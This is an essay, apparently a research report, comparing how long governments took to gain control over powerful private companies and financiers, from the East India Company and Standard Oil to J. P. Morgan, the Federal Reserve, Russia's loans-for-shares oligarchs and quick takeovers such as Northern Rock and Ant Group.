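The model explains the direction of change better than its timing. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that companies had outgrown the courts years, possibly decades, before the reforms. They explain the delay by factors outside the model: more voters had to suffer from the problem, resentments left by the Civil War had to fade, cheap national magazines had to start exposing corporate abuses, and Roosevelt had to become president. Antitrust also fits the model awkwardly. Congress gave the job to the courts in 1890 and added a commission only in 1914. Break-up is among the rarest and largest penalties, and Standard fought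 it hard but lost. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is because courts are harder to subvert when the opponent is a powerful public body rather than an injured individual.

### Did the state really wake up late?

In *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, the historian William Novak (2023) traces hostility to monopoly back to the American Revolution and treats the Sherman Act as one part of a much larger effort to control business. He rejects the view that a weak government noticed monopoly around 1890 and then did little about it. When Sherman introduced his bill, he quoted a Michigan judge who had recently condemned a combination of match manufacturers. By about 1900, 27 states and territories had antimonopoly statutes and 15 had constitutional provisions. States also set up commissions to regulate gas, water, electricity and streetcars, and by 1928 nearly every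 state had one.

Other evidence supports Novak on how early the states began. In *The History of the Standard Oil Company*, the journalist Ida Tarbell described "a constant warfare" against Standard in Ohio's courts and legislature between 1882 and 1892. Several states passed antitrust laws in 1889, and counting these would shorten the delay to the first statute from 11 years to 10. On this view, governments outside Washington, at least, recognized the problem well before 1888, and more of the delay came from their struggle with companies that could move elsewhere.

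But a long list of laws is better evidence that states tried to control companies than that they succeeded. Ohio fought Standard for a decade and won, but the company then reorganized in New Jersey. Novak has a stronger case with public utilities, which could not move their pipes and tracks to another state, and with Texas, where Standard wanted to do business and the state could make that risky.

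## Financial oligarchs in the United States and Russia

A *financial oligarch* is a private person whose credit or assets the government cannot do without. Rockefeller was richer than J. P. Morgan, but the US Treasury needed Morgan's credit in 1895. The word "oligarch" now usually refers to Russians, but the American lawyer Louis Brandeis (1913), in *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It*, called the investment banker the dominant element in "our financial oligarchy".

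### Morgan's power

The Treasury's shortage of gold became acute in January 1895, when people withdrew $45 million. Bond sales had helped only briefly, because banks paid for the bonds in gold and then quickly got gold back by turning in paper money (Garber and Grilli, 1985, *The Belmont-Morgan Syndicate as an Optimal Investment Banking Contract*). In February, Morgan and August Belmont, who represented the Rothschilds, agreed to supply $65.1 million in gold, at least half of it from Europe, for bonds with a face value of $62.3 million. They also promised to do what they could to protect the Treasury from further withdrawals. *The Morgan-Belmont Syndicate of 1895 and Intervention in the Foreign-Exchange Market* (Simon, 1968) describes the government as having "subcontracted" its responsibility for monetary stability for eight months.

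In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, which took deposits as banks did but kept much less cash. Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, recount that J.P. Morgan sent the banker Benjamin Strong to examine the Knickerbocker Trust. Strong could not tell in time whether it was solvent, so Morgan refused to help, and the Knickerbocker suspended operations. According to Bruner (2026), in *Before the Fed, J.P. Morgan WAS America's Central Bank*, the Treasury supplied about half of the money for the wider rescue and let Morgan, a private banker, decide which firms got it.

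A House inquiry of 1912 and 1913 documented how far this power reached in ordinary times. The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) lists 341 directorships that Morgan's firm and four allied banks held in 112 corporations. That average of about three seats per company suggests influence more than control. The testimony of George F. Baker, the chairman of one of the banks, is more persuasive evidence of the group's power. He could not name one securities issue of $10 million or more in the previous ten years that went ahead without a member of the group taking part.

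The committee found no formal agreement to control the country's credit, and as far as it could tell, the bankers had broken no law, though the national banks had refused to open their books to it. If the bankers had acted legally, prosecutors could do little, and any remedy had to come from Congress.

### What three laws took from the bankers

The Federal Reserve Act, passed in December 1913, nine months after Morgan's death, ended private bankers' position as the only large lenders in a panic. It created twelve regional Reserve Banks that could issue currency and lend it to member banks against short-term business loans. A sound bank short of cash no longer had to persuade Morgan's circle to save it.

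The Act left bankers a large role in running the new system. Member banks owned the stock of each Reserve Bank and elected six of its nine directors. A Federal Reserve Board in Washington, which included the Treasury secretary, supervised the Reserve Banks but had limited powers. It had to approve any change in the interest rate a Reserve Bank charged, but it could not order one. Each Reserve Bank also decided on its own *open-market operations*, the purchases and sales of securities that add money to the banking system or drain it. Benjamin Strong was the first head of the New York Reserve Bank.

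In the 1920s the Reserve Banks began voluntarily coordinating their open-market operations. *Banking Act of 1935*, by Richardson, Komai and Gou, describes how this failed in the Depression. The Reserve Banks bought securities on an unprecedented scale in early 1932, but disagreed that summer and stopped. During the bank runs of early 1933, several refused to take part in joint operations or to help other Reserve Banks.

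Congress passed the Banking Act of 1933 that June, three months after the Emergency Banking Act had let federal officials decide which closed banks could reopen. The new law took three things from bankers:

- Firms could no longer both take deposits and underwrite corporate securities. J. P. Morgan & Co. kept its deposits, and several of its partners left in 1935 to found Morgan Stanley.
- A temporary federal insurance fund protected small depositors, so their savings no longer depended on whether richer bankers chose to rescue a bank.
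- Decisions about open-market operations became binding on every Reserve Bank, although the twelve heads of those banks still made them.

The ban on combining deposits and securities came twenty years after the Pujo Committee recommended something similar. At the time of the committee's hearings, national banks were already setting up separate companies to trade securities, and Baker agreed at the hearings that his bank's company existed to do what the bank could not lawfully do. The committee worried that bankers who controlled deposits could use them to finance their own ventures and deny credit to competitors.

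The Banking Act of 1935 took away the Reserve Banks' control of monetary policy. It gave the Board in Washington, which previously had no votes on open-market operations, seven of the twelve. The Daily Economy's *Remaking the Fed* notes that this was the Board's first majority on the committee. The Board could now also set the reserves member banks had to hold, and the Reserve Banks had to submit their lending rates to it every two weeks. The Act made deposit insurance permanent and put the insurer, a federal agency, in charge of winding up failed banks.

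### Eighteen years or forty

| Counting from | Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | Banking Act of 1933 | Banking Act of 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan's gold contract, 1895 | 18 years | 38 years | 40 years |
| Panic of 1907 | 6 years | 26 years | 28 years |

The best date for effective control is 1935, because by then public officials could outvote the Reserve Banks and Morgan's firm had given up half its business to obey the law. Counted from the gold contract, the delay was therefore 40 years. Counting from 1907 makes Congress look quicker, but it leaves out twelve years in which the government might have needed Morgan again at any time.

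A much earlier date is reasonable if the only question is whether the government could borrow without Morgan. That dependence ended by 1917 at the latest, and perhaps within a year of the 1895 gold contract. In 1896 the Treasury sold $100 million in bonds to the public, and bids far exceeded the amount on offer. During the First World War it borrowed billions through the Liberty Loans, with the Reserve Banks as its agents. Congress had also caused part of the dependence in 1895 by refusing to let the Treasury borrow in other ways. But the later date is better if the question includes the wider power to decide who gets money in a panic, which the 1907 rescue had left to Morgan.

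The United States took roughly the first 12 of the 40 years to recognize the problem. Morgan's contract was controversial at once, but the political fight was mostly about gold and silver, and few people in Congress asked who should lend in a panic. Deciding what to do took another six years. The remaining 22 were mainly a capacity delay, because the country had a public Board but had not given it the power to direct the system.

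### Reclamation or partnership?

Bankers helped design the Federal Reserve. In November 1910, six men met secretly at a club on Jekyll Island, Georgia, to write a plan for banking reform. *The Meeting at Jekyll Island*, by Richardson and Romero, lists Henry Davison, a Morgan partner, and Frank Vanderlip, the president of National City Bank, among them. Both firms belonged to the inner group that the Pujo Committee later described. The men kept the meeting secret because they did not think the public would welcome their plan, according to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Act Signed into Law*.

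Another of the six, the banker Paul Warburg, almost invited suspicion. According to *The Art of Invisible Governance in Progressive Banking Reform*, he opened his book on the Federal Reserve's origins with a long quotation about the "money power" as an invisible government, then remarked on how closely the passage applied to the Federal Reserve Act.

DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, says nearly the opposite, that the Pujo inquiry led Congress to create the Federal Reserve to reduce bankers' control of the money supply. The Pujo Committee's words don't support such a direct link. The committee left currency reform to another subcommittee, and it thought defects in the currency system had "no appreciable effect" on the concentration of credit. The panic of 1907 is a more likely source of the Federal Reserve Act, and after the panic many bankers wanted a central bank too.

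The law Congress passed also differed somewhat from the bankers' plan. The Jekyll Island proposal led to a bill for a National Reserve Association, but Congress never passed it. Woodrow Wilson and the Democrats kept much of its design but put a Board of presidential appointees in charge, and Wilson refused the bankers' request for seats on the Board. So the system of 1913 was a partnership in which bankers ran most of the daily business and the government had a limited veto.

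The 1935 Act changed that balance enough to count as reclamation. The magazine Financial History (2016) compares the original Federal Reserve Act to the Articles of Confederation, the loose agreement that preceded the US Constitution. Bankers fought the administration's first draft of the 1935 Act, but the American Bankers Association endorsed the final version as "basically sound". The Act also benefited bankers by limiting shareholders' losses to their investment. Until then, shareholders in most failed commercial banks had lost their investment and could owe roughly as much again. As Richardson and colleagues observe, bankers now faced less liability while a public agency dealt with bank failures.

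The New York Reserve Bank kept a special role. It carries out the Federal Reserve's trades, and its president has a permanent vote, while the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents now share four. The Mercatus Center still calls the Reserve Banks "quasi-private". But New York's one vote in twelve cannot overrule the Board, and carrying out the system's decisions gives the bank much less power than making them would.

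Bruner doubts that the Federal Reserve was an improvement on Morgan. Morgan ended the 1907 panic in about three weeks, and Bruner found no archival evidence that Morgan had caused it or plotted to monopolize finance. The Federal Reserve's record in the early 1930s was far worse. That is a fair criticism of how the Federal Reserve used its power, but nobody had elected Morgan, and the country had no assurance that his successor would be as capable.

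Bruner also fears that politicians could capture a central bank to finance government debt. The Senate had a similar fear in 1935. The first draft of the banking bill would have let the president replace four of the Board's seven members at any time and, through them, replace the heads of all the Reserve Banks within a year. Senators removed the Treasury secretary and another Treasury official from the Board and gave its members fourteen-year terms. Congress took power from the bankers without giving it to the president, whereas in Russia the president got it.

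### How Russia's bankers gained their companies

In 1995 the Russian government was collecting too little tax to pay wages and pensions on time. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend the government money and hold shares in large state companies as collateral. Under this program, known as *loans-for-shares*, banks bid for the right to make each loan. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares, and lenders generally arranged to sell them to their own affiliates.

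The government never repaid the loans, and the auctions were hardly competitive. Potanin's bank ran the auction for Norilsk Nickel, a huge metals producer, and disqualified a rival that had bid about twice as much as Potanin's side, which won. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, helped run the sale of the oil company Yukos, and his group got 78% of it for about $310 million through a loan auction and a linked investment tender. Less than two years later, investors valued Yukos at several billion dollars.

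The loans came to less than $1 billion, while the International Monetary Fund agreed in early 1996 to lend Russia about $10 billion, so the Russian state could probably have managed without the bankers' credit. President Boris Yeltsin needed the bankers more than the state did, because he was unpopular and faced an election in June 1996. His main opponent was a Communist who might have taken the companies back, and the lenders could not sell the shares until after the vote, so they had a strong reason to keep Yeltsin in office.

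The Russian businessmen financed Boris Yeltsin's 1996 campaign, and the two largest private media owners, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, used their television networks to support him. Yeltsin won the runoff with 54% of the vote and made Vladimir Potanin a first deputy prime minister. By the definition used for Morgan, the Russians were more clearly financial oligarchs in 1996 than in 1995, but even in 1996 it was mostly the president who needed them.

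### From the Kremlin meeting to the sale of Yukos

The oligarchs' hold on the Russian government weakened before anyone acted against them. Russia defaulted on its domestic debt in August 1998, and several of the oligarchs' banks collapsed, though they kept most of their oil and metals businesses. Oil prices then rose, which gave the government money of its own.

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. That June prosecutors jailed Gusinsky, whose network had criticized the government, and released him after three days. He later agreed to sell his media companies to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom if prosecutors dropped the charges. In July Putin met 21 leading businessmen in the Kremlin. They reportedly reached an understanding that the state would not reopen the privatizations of the 1990s if the businessmen stayed out of politics. Nobody published any terms, and participants have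 described them differently.

Khodorkovsky, by then Russia's richest man, did not stay out of politics. He gave money to opposition parties, and his oil company, Yukos, lobbied parliament against higher oil taxes. He also discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Armed officers arrested him on his plane in Siberia on October 25, 2003, and prosecutors charged him with fraud and tax evasion. The tax authorities then demanded billions of dollars from Yukos.

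On December 19, 2004, the government auctioned Yukos's main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, to collect the debt. An almost unknown company, created about two weeks earlier, won with a bid of $9.35 billion. Within days the state oil company Rosneft bought the winning bidder. Rosneft's chairman was Igor Sechin, who was also Putin's deputy chief of staff.

### Why it took nine years instead of forty

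| Counting from | Kremlin understanding, 2000 | Khodorkovsky's arrest, 2003 | Sale of Yukos's main unit, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans-for-shares, 1995 | 5 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| Yeltsin's re-election, 1996 | 4 years | 7 years | 8 years |

Putin did not ask parliament for a law against oligarchs, so the time to a first statute cannot be measured. The best date for control is 2004, when the state took the most valuable asset of Khodorkovsky, the oligarch who had defied it most openly. The understanding of 2000 is too early, since he ignored it for three years.

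About half of the nine years passed under Yeltsin, who owed the oligarchs his re-election. Once Putin decided to act against Khodorkovsky, the state needed only 14 months from the arrest to take Yuganskneftegaz, compared with the four and a half years the Standard Oil case took to get through the American courts.

Several things made this possible. Recognition took no time, because Russians had watched the auctions and widely considered them theft. The decision did not require a majority in two legislative chambers. Prosecutors, tax inspectors and a state oil company already existed, so the state had to build little new capacity. Yukos could not move its oil fields to another jurisdiction, the way Standard Oil had moved its legal home to New Jersey. Most importantly, Yukos could sue but had little chance of stopping the sale in a Russian court. It obtained a temporary order from a bankruptcy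 court in Texas, but the sale went ahead anyway.

In the United States, much of the delay came from debate that changed the result, such as the Senate's months of hearings in 1935. If Congress had simply obeyed Roosevelt, it would have acted faster, but the White House would have controlled the Federal Reserve.

### Control by the public and control by a ruler

Power comes under *public control* when officials use it under rules that apply to everyone, independent courts can overturn what they do, and voters can replace the people in charge. It comes under a *ruler's control* when one person can overrule the private owner and nobody else can overrule that person. The owner loses that power in both cases, but a ruler can act much faster, as China's government showed when it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in 2020.

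The Federal Reserve meets the standard of public control imperfectly. Its governors are unelected, and their long terms protect them from both voters and presidents. But voters elect Congress, which can rewrite the Fed's powers, as it did with laws passed in 1933 and 1935. Bankers who opposed those laws could testify, campaign and sue without expecting to go to prison for it.

The state's treatment of Yukos fails the first part of the standard because similar companies were not treated alike. Sibneft, an oil company that Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich had also acquired through loans-for-shares, had used similar low-tax regions inside Russia. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody, while Abramovich stayed on good terms with the Kremlin, and Gazprom paid about $13 billion for control of Sibneft in 2005.

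Two international rulings on Russia's treatment of Yukos came years after the company had ceased to exist. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its defense, had imposed some penalties unlawfully and had collected the debt with disproportionate haste. But it accepted that much of the tax claim had a legal basis, and it did not find political motives proved. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further in 2014. It concluded that Russia's real aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and it awarded the former majority owners more than $50 billion.

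Public approval of a seizure does not give the public control over it if voters hear mainly the government's side and no domestic court will stop the next seizure. Putin's defenders can correctly say that he had won an election, that most Russians resented the oligarchs, and that Yukos had avoided taxes. But by the time he ran again in March 2004, the state controlled all the main national television networks, including the two that Berezovsky and Gusinsky had used in 1996.

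In the same years, Russia also did something closer to public reclamation. In 2002 it introduced a mineral extraction tax that applied to every oil company under a published formula, and as prices rose, the tax brought the budget a growing share of oil revenue. This recovered money from the oligarchs by law, without arresting anyone. The 2004 seizure of Yuganskneftegaz, by contrast, gave a state company more oil and gave other businessmen a reason to obey the president. It counts as reclamation by the state, after a delay of nine years, but not by the public, so 2004 can't serve as the end date for public reclamation.

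## Which crises prompted action, and the delays compared

Britain and the United States took 31 to 45 years to gain effective control over the companies and bankers in these cases. Russia took nine, although control there went to the president rather than the public. The table gives the year of each step, the number of years since the start, and the event that came just before it.

| Case | Start | First statute | Effective control | End of independent power |
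|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1757 | 1773 (16 years), after the credit crisis of 1772 | 1788 (31 years), after the directors refused to pay for troops | 1858 (101 years), after the rebellion of 1857 |
| American railroads | 1865 | 1887 (22 years), after the Wabash ruling of 1886 | 1910 (45 years), after a Supreme Court ruling for the commission | Not reached |
| Industrial trusts | 1879 | 1890 (11 years), after the investigations of 1888 | 1911 (32 years), after the federal lawsuit of 1906 | Not reached |
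| American financiers | 1895 | 1913 (18 years), after the panic of 1907 | 1935 (40 years), after the bank runs of 1933 | Not reached |
| Russian oligarchs | 1995 | None | 2004 (9 years, by a ruler), after Khodorkovsky's arrest in 2003 | Not reached |

Only the East India Company lost all of its independent power. American railroads, Standard Oil's successors and the large banks kept making their own decisions under public supervision.

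The first statutes are the firmest dates, though counting state laws would move the railroads' to 1871 and the trusts' to 1889. Historians could reasonably dispute most of the others:

- The East India Company's start could be 1765, or 1687 if its government of Madras already counts. Control could date from 1784 or only from 1858, so the delay could be anything from 19 to 171 years.
- The railroads' start could be the mid-1850s and control could date from 1906, for a delay of 41 to about 55 years.
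- The trusts' start could be 1888 and control could date from 1914, for a delay of 23 to 35 years.
- The American financiers' start could be 1907, for a delay of 28 years. If control means only that the Treasury could borrow without Morgan, the delay from 1895 was at most 22 years. The Russian start could be 1996, for a delay of 8.

With other dates, the British and American delays would look much less alike.

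In all four British and American cases, about half or more of the delay came after the first law. Britain needed another 15 years to gain effective control, and the United States needed 23 with the railroads, 21 with the trusts and 22 with the bankers. An earlier crisis might have brought the first law sooner, but governments would still have had to correct weak laws, build agencies and win in court. So if faster technology brought crises sooner, it would directly shorten only part of the delay.

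Faster communications did not obviously shorten the delays. In the 1770s, a letter between London and Calcutta took about half a year. Congress could follow the railroads and bankers by telegraph, yet all three American delays were longer than the British one.

### From event to law

Four of the laws followed a well-known event:

- The Regulating Act of June 1773 came 12 months after the banker Alexander Fordyce fled to France on June 8, 1772, the date Wilson, in *On this day*, gives.
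- The Government of India Act of August 1858 came about 15 months after the rebellion began.
- The Interstate Commerce Act of February 4, 1887, came 102 days after the Wabash ruling.
- The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 came six years and two months after the panic of October 1907.

The East India Company was in trouble well before Fordyce fled. *The East India Company crisis of 1772* (Bowen, 2009) describes deep unease about the Company's finances in the summer of 1771. Its officials in Bengal had far exceeded their limits on issuing bills that the Company had to pay in London. These bills rose from £296,562 in 1770–71 to £1,577,959 the next year. Parliament took almost two years to act, counting from July 1771. The crash still counts as a trigger because, according to the University of Cambridge, the credit freeze sped up the Company's loss of independence.

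The 102 days between the Wabash ruling and the Act are more misleading, because both chambers had already passed railroad bills before the Court ruled. A quick law can also achieve little at first. *Light on the Law*, an 1887 handbook from Railway Age, shows that the Act took effect on April 5, 1887, and that on April 23 the new commission suspended the Act's short-haul rule for the transcontinental railroads.

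In May 1908, soon after the panic of 1907, Congress passed a stopgap law that let groups of banks issue emergency currency and set up a commission to study reform. Private bankers kept their role as lenders in a panic. Morgan's rescue had worked, which probably made a permanent law seem less urgent. In 1933, when private bankers could not stop the runs, Congress passed a major banking law within months.

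No acute crisis prompted the Sherman Act. American Heritage traces the first pressure for it to farmers, who had been in a fairly steady depression since the Civil War. Small businesses such as grocers also opposed the trusts, and EBSCO adds that popular books such as Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* increased public concern. Both parties included vague antimonopoly statements in their 1888 platforms. President Benjamin Harrison signed the Act on July 2, 1890 (Schlager Group), after Congress had passed it with one dissenting vote. A legislature can therefore act without a crisis, but this law was easy to support because it left the hard questions to judges and prosecutors, who did little with it against industrial companies for more than a decade.

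### Crises that produced little

The Bengal famine was by far the deadliest of these crises. The Environment & Society Portal dates it from 1769 to 1773 and puts the deaths at up to ten million, a third of the population. Reports of it started a debate in Europe about British rule, but Parliament passed no law to control the Company until the Company ran out of money.

Some scholars give the famine more weight. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that scandals such as the famine led to the Company's "creeping nationalization". *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces* (2023) goes further, arguing that the British caused the famine and that their response stimulated state formation. Both may be right about the long run, because the scandal made the Company harder to defend. But neither shows that Parliament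 would have acted in 1773 if the Company had still been paying its bills.

The panic of 1873 began when a bank that had financed a railroad failed. The House passed a bill to regulate railroad rates the following year, but the Senate ignored it, and Congress took another 13 years to pass a law.

The panic of 1893 led to a depression in which unemployment reached 18%. President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief for the unemployed and would not abandon the gold standard, according to the Independent Institute's summary of *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the economic historian Robert Higgs. The depression also increased private power, because it drained the Treasury's gold and the government turned to the banker J. P. Morgan in 1895.

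### Threats to the state and harm to people without votes

One explanation for this record is that governments act faster when a crisis threatens their own money or authority than when it hurts people who cannot vote. The best evidence comes from India, whose people had no vote in Parliament during either the famine or the rebellion of 1857. The famine killed millions and did not by itself produce a law. The rebellion killed far fewer people, but it threatened British rule, and Parliament replaced the Company within 15 months.

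In 1770 Britain had no department that could govern Bengal, whereas by 1858 it had the Board of Control. Parliament would therefore have found a takeover much harder in 1770, even if the famine had alarmed it more.

The explanation fits the United States less well. Many of the farmers who complained about railroads could vote, and they still waited 22 years after the Civil War for a federal law. The trusts posed no immediate threat to the government, yet Congress acted two years after the first trust agreement became public.

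In 1895 the US government responded to a threat to its own finances by relying more on a private banker, which contradicts the simple view that crises prompt states to regain control. Russia did much the same a century later.

A better explanation may be which side needed the other. By 1773 the East India Company owed money to both the government and the Bank of England, according to History Home's *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, and it needed another loan to survive, so Parliament could set conditions. Banks likewise needed federal help to reopen in 1933. In 1895 and 1995 the government needed the money, so the lenders had the stronger position. This rule fits the financial crises well, but it is based on those same crises, so it would have to predict others correctly before anyone should rely on it.

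### Windows, focusing events and ratchets

One of the best-known theories of why some crises lead to laws and others do not comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as three streams of activity: a problem stream of issues competing for attention, a policy stream of proposed solutions, and a politics stream that includes the balance between parties and the national mood. When the streams come together, a *policy window* opens, and supporters of a change have a chance to push it through.

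Kingdon's theory implies that the time from crisis to law depends on the size of the disaster, whether a bill is ready, and whether the people in power want it. These cases fit the theory well. Congress had two railroad bills ready in 1886 but no agreed banking plan in 1907, and in 1874 the Senate did not want the House's railroad bill.

A proposal for state control can take decades to win enough political support. In 1773 Lord North argued that the Crown would govern the East India Company's territory in India better than the Company's directors, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. The Crown took control in 1858, 85 years later.

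The theory's weakness is that a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find a missing stream. It also does not easily explain why issues can stay on the agenda for years without any change in policy, a problem that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed such periods to *policy monopolies*, stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the decisions. British policy on India between charter reviews looks much like a policy monopoly, since most of Parliament left it to the directors and the Board of Control.

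Thomas Birkland, a co-author of *During Disaster*, defined the events that draw attention to a problem more strictly. A *potential focusing event* is sudden, relatively rare, and either does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

The credit crisis of 1772 fits this definition closely, because a London bank failed and the panic spread within days. The famine does not fit, because it developed over years and each report took about half a year to reach London. Parliament may have responded slowly because the news was slow, rather than because the victims had no votes. The rebellion of 1857 was sudden, and by then news from India took weeks instead of months, so comparing it with the famine cannot show which explanation is right.

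Birkland called these events "potential" because many of them change nothing. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings capture attention but do not often lead to new policy, while the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They also warn that many laws passed after disasters mostly send more money to existing institutions. That describes Parliament's 1773 loan to the East India Company, though not the Regulating Act that came with it.

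The Sherman Act needs a different explanation, because the trusts reached the agenda gradually, through years of complaints, state lawsuits and investigations. DeLeo and colleagues point out that new diseases usually reach the agenda in the same way, as case counts and other indicators accumulate.

In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs argues that government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterward, but not all the way back, because some of the new institutions survive and people have come to accept a larger role for government. He calls this the *ratchet effect*. He thinks a crisis has this result only if the prevailing ideas favor government action, and this is how he explains why Cleveland refused to intervene in the 1890s and why the response to the Great Depression was so different.

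The ratchet fits the East India Company, because the charter acts from 1793 to 1853 took powers away from it and returned none of importance. It only partly fits the railroads. Wisconsin repealed its railroad law after two years, and the Supreme Court stripped the federal commission of most of its power over rates. But the commission survived, so Congress could strengthen it in 1906 instead of starting again.

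The economist Tyler Cowen objected that governments also grow without such crises. He pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy (quoted in Econlib 2014). Sweden does not refute Higgs's theory, because Higgs did not claim that crises were the only cause, but it suggests, as the Sherman Act does, that some laws would have come without a crisis.

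### Were the company-states already finished?

Phillips and Sharman give individual crises a much smaller role. In their account, company-states thrived while European governments were too weak to rule distant places themselves. From the mid-eighteenth century, wars between European powers spread around the world and became more expensive. The companies had to raise larger armies and tax more people, and governing came to cost more than they earned. Meanwhile, European states built professional administrations that could run colonies directly, so they no longer needed the companies. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Phillips and Sharman add that company-states lost legitimacy as people came to see public power and private business as separate.

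If they are right, the rebellion of 1857 determined when the East India Company's rule ended, but it would have ended before long anyway. Two other companies support this view:

- The Dutch East India Company had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas in the seventeenth century. For most of the eighteenth, governing its territories cost more than it earned from trade. It was bankrupt by 1800, and its territories later became the basis of a Dutch colonial empire.
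- The Hudson's Bay Company ruled a vast part of what is now Canada. The British government and the Canadian colonies came to doubt that it could keep the land out of American hands, and the government bought out its ruling rights. The company gave them up by 1870 but continued as an ordinary business.

Both companies kept state-like powers for about 200 years after their founding charters. Counted the same way, the English company kept them for 258 years, from 1600 to 1858. The 101-year figure counts only from Plassey.

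Late in the nineteenth century, European governments chartered new companies to rule colonies in Africa and the Pacific. Most soon collapsed or kept losing money, which is good evidence that the old model no longer worked. Krause, who reviewed *Outsourcing Empire*, questions how independent the earlier companies were, since legally they acted overseas on behalf of European rulers. But Parliament's long struggle with the East India Company shows that having legal authority over a company did not guarantee that it would obey.

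Phillips and Sharman's account is better at explaining the century in which the companies declined than the year each lost its powers. The English and Dutch companies both faced rising military costs, but they lost their powers more than half a century apart. The more immediate causes were bankruptcy for the Dutch company and rebellion for the English one.

The theory is also hard to apply to the American cases. Congress regulated the railroads because the country still needed them. The Federal Reserve comes closer to fitting the theory, because once it could lend in a panic, the country had less need of someone like Morgan.

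### Only cases in which the state won

All of these cases are on the list because a state eventually gained control, so success looks more certain, and probably faster, than it would in a fair sample. Suppose ten companies gained state-like power, and governments gained control of four of them after 31, 32, 40 and 45 years, while the other six were still independent after a century. The average delay among the four successes is 37 years, but studying only those four wouldn't reveal that governments had just a 40% chance of gaining control within 45 years.

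Without a list of every company that held such power, nobody can calculate what proportion lost it. Adding the Dutch East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company does not solve this problem, because they lost their powers too. They do show that private rule can end without a state overcoming a company's resistance, since the Dutch company went bankrupt and the Hudson's Bay Company accepted payment.

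The governments in the main cases were also unusually strong and had legal authority over the companies. None depended on a foreign company outside its legal authority, as Ukraine has depended on SpaceX.

The three American cases are not fully independent evidence either. The same Congress and Supreme Court dealt with all of them, and some people, such as Theodore Roosevelt and Morgan, were involved in more than one. Officials also reused earlier solutions. The National Archives notes that the railroad commission became a model for many later agencies.

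Even so, a few cases can disprove a general claim. These show that a first statute does not reliably bring control within a few years, and that a legislature can sometimes act within months of a crisis. They are too few to predict how long the next case will take or how likely the state is to win. They also do not establish which kind of crisis is most effective at prompting action, because some of the crises that threatened the state came when much of the solution already existed.

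## Cases in which governments took control within days or months

On December 28, 1917, the federal government took over the country's railroads, two days after President Woodrow Wilson announced that it would. In peacetime, it had needed 45 years to gain effective control of them. States can therefore act quickly. Governments have taken control of other private companies within days, and in 2026 the United States moved about as fast against an AI developer.

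### Railroads and banks

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads tried to coordinate their traffic voluntarily. But by winter, loaded freight cars clogged the eastern ports and ships waited for coal. Congress had earlier passed laws against pooling and combination to restrain the railroads, and these laws made it harder for them to share cars and tracks.

Wilson took over the railroads under a clause in a 1916 army funding act that let the president seize transport systems in wartime. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, while most of the companies' staff kept running the trains. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years to June 1917 and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo soon raised freight rates by about a quarter, a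 general increase of the kind the Interstate Commerce Commission had refused the companies in 1911. The owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, after 26 months of federal control that cost taxpayers more than $1 billion.

Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday, March 4, 1933, when most states had already closed or restricted their banks. Early on Monday he closed every bank in the country. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that gave him doubtful authority to close banks in peacetime. On Thursday Congress removed that doubt by passing the Emergency Banking Act, which approved what he had done and let federal officials decide which banks could reopen. The House allowed 40 minutes of debate, and few members had seen a copy of the bill. The first banks reopened on March 13, and within two weeks people had returned more than half of their hoarded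 cash to the banks. Several thousand weaker banks stayed closed, many permanently.

Britain had no suitable law for taking over a bank when depositors began a run on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in September 2007. Ministers spent five months looking for a private buyer, then announced on February 17, 2008, that the state would take the bank over. Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act by February 21, and the Treasury owned Northern Rock the next day. It sold the main business almost four years later.

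For one year, the 2008 Act let ministers take over other failing banks, so they needed only a weekend to act when Bradford & Bingley failed that September. In October the government announced a general rescue and five days later agreed terms with three much larger banks, RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS, putting £37 billion into them in return for shares. The banks formally consented, though they had little choice. The state did not sell its last shares in RBS, by then called NatWest, until 2025. In the same week of October 2008, the Treasury froze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under an anti-terrorism act of 2001. The act also covered threats to the British economy, so the Treasury did not have to accuse the bank of terrorism.

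### Ant Group

The Chinese state intervened in Ant Group although the company was not failing. Ant ran the payment app Alipay and had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of loans, but held only about 2% of that credit on its own balance sheet. On October 24, 2020, its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On November 2 the regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's share sale because the regulatory environment had changed. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record.

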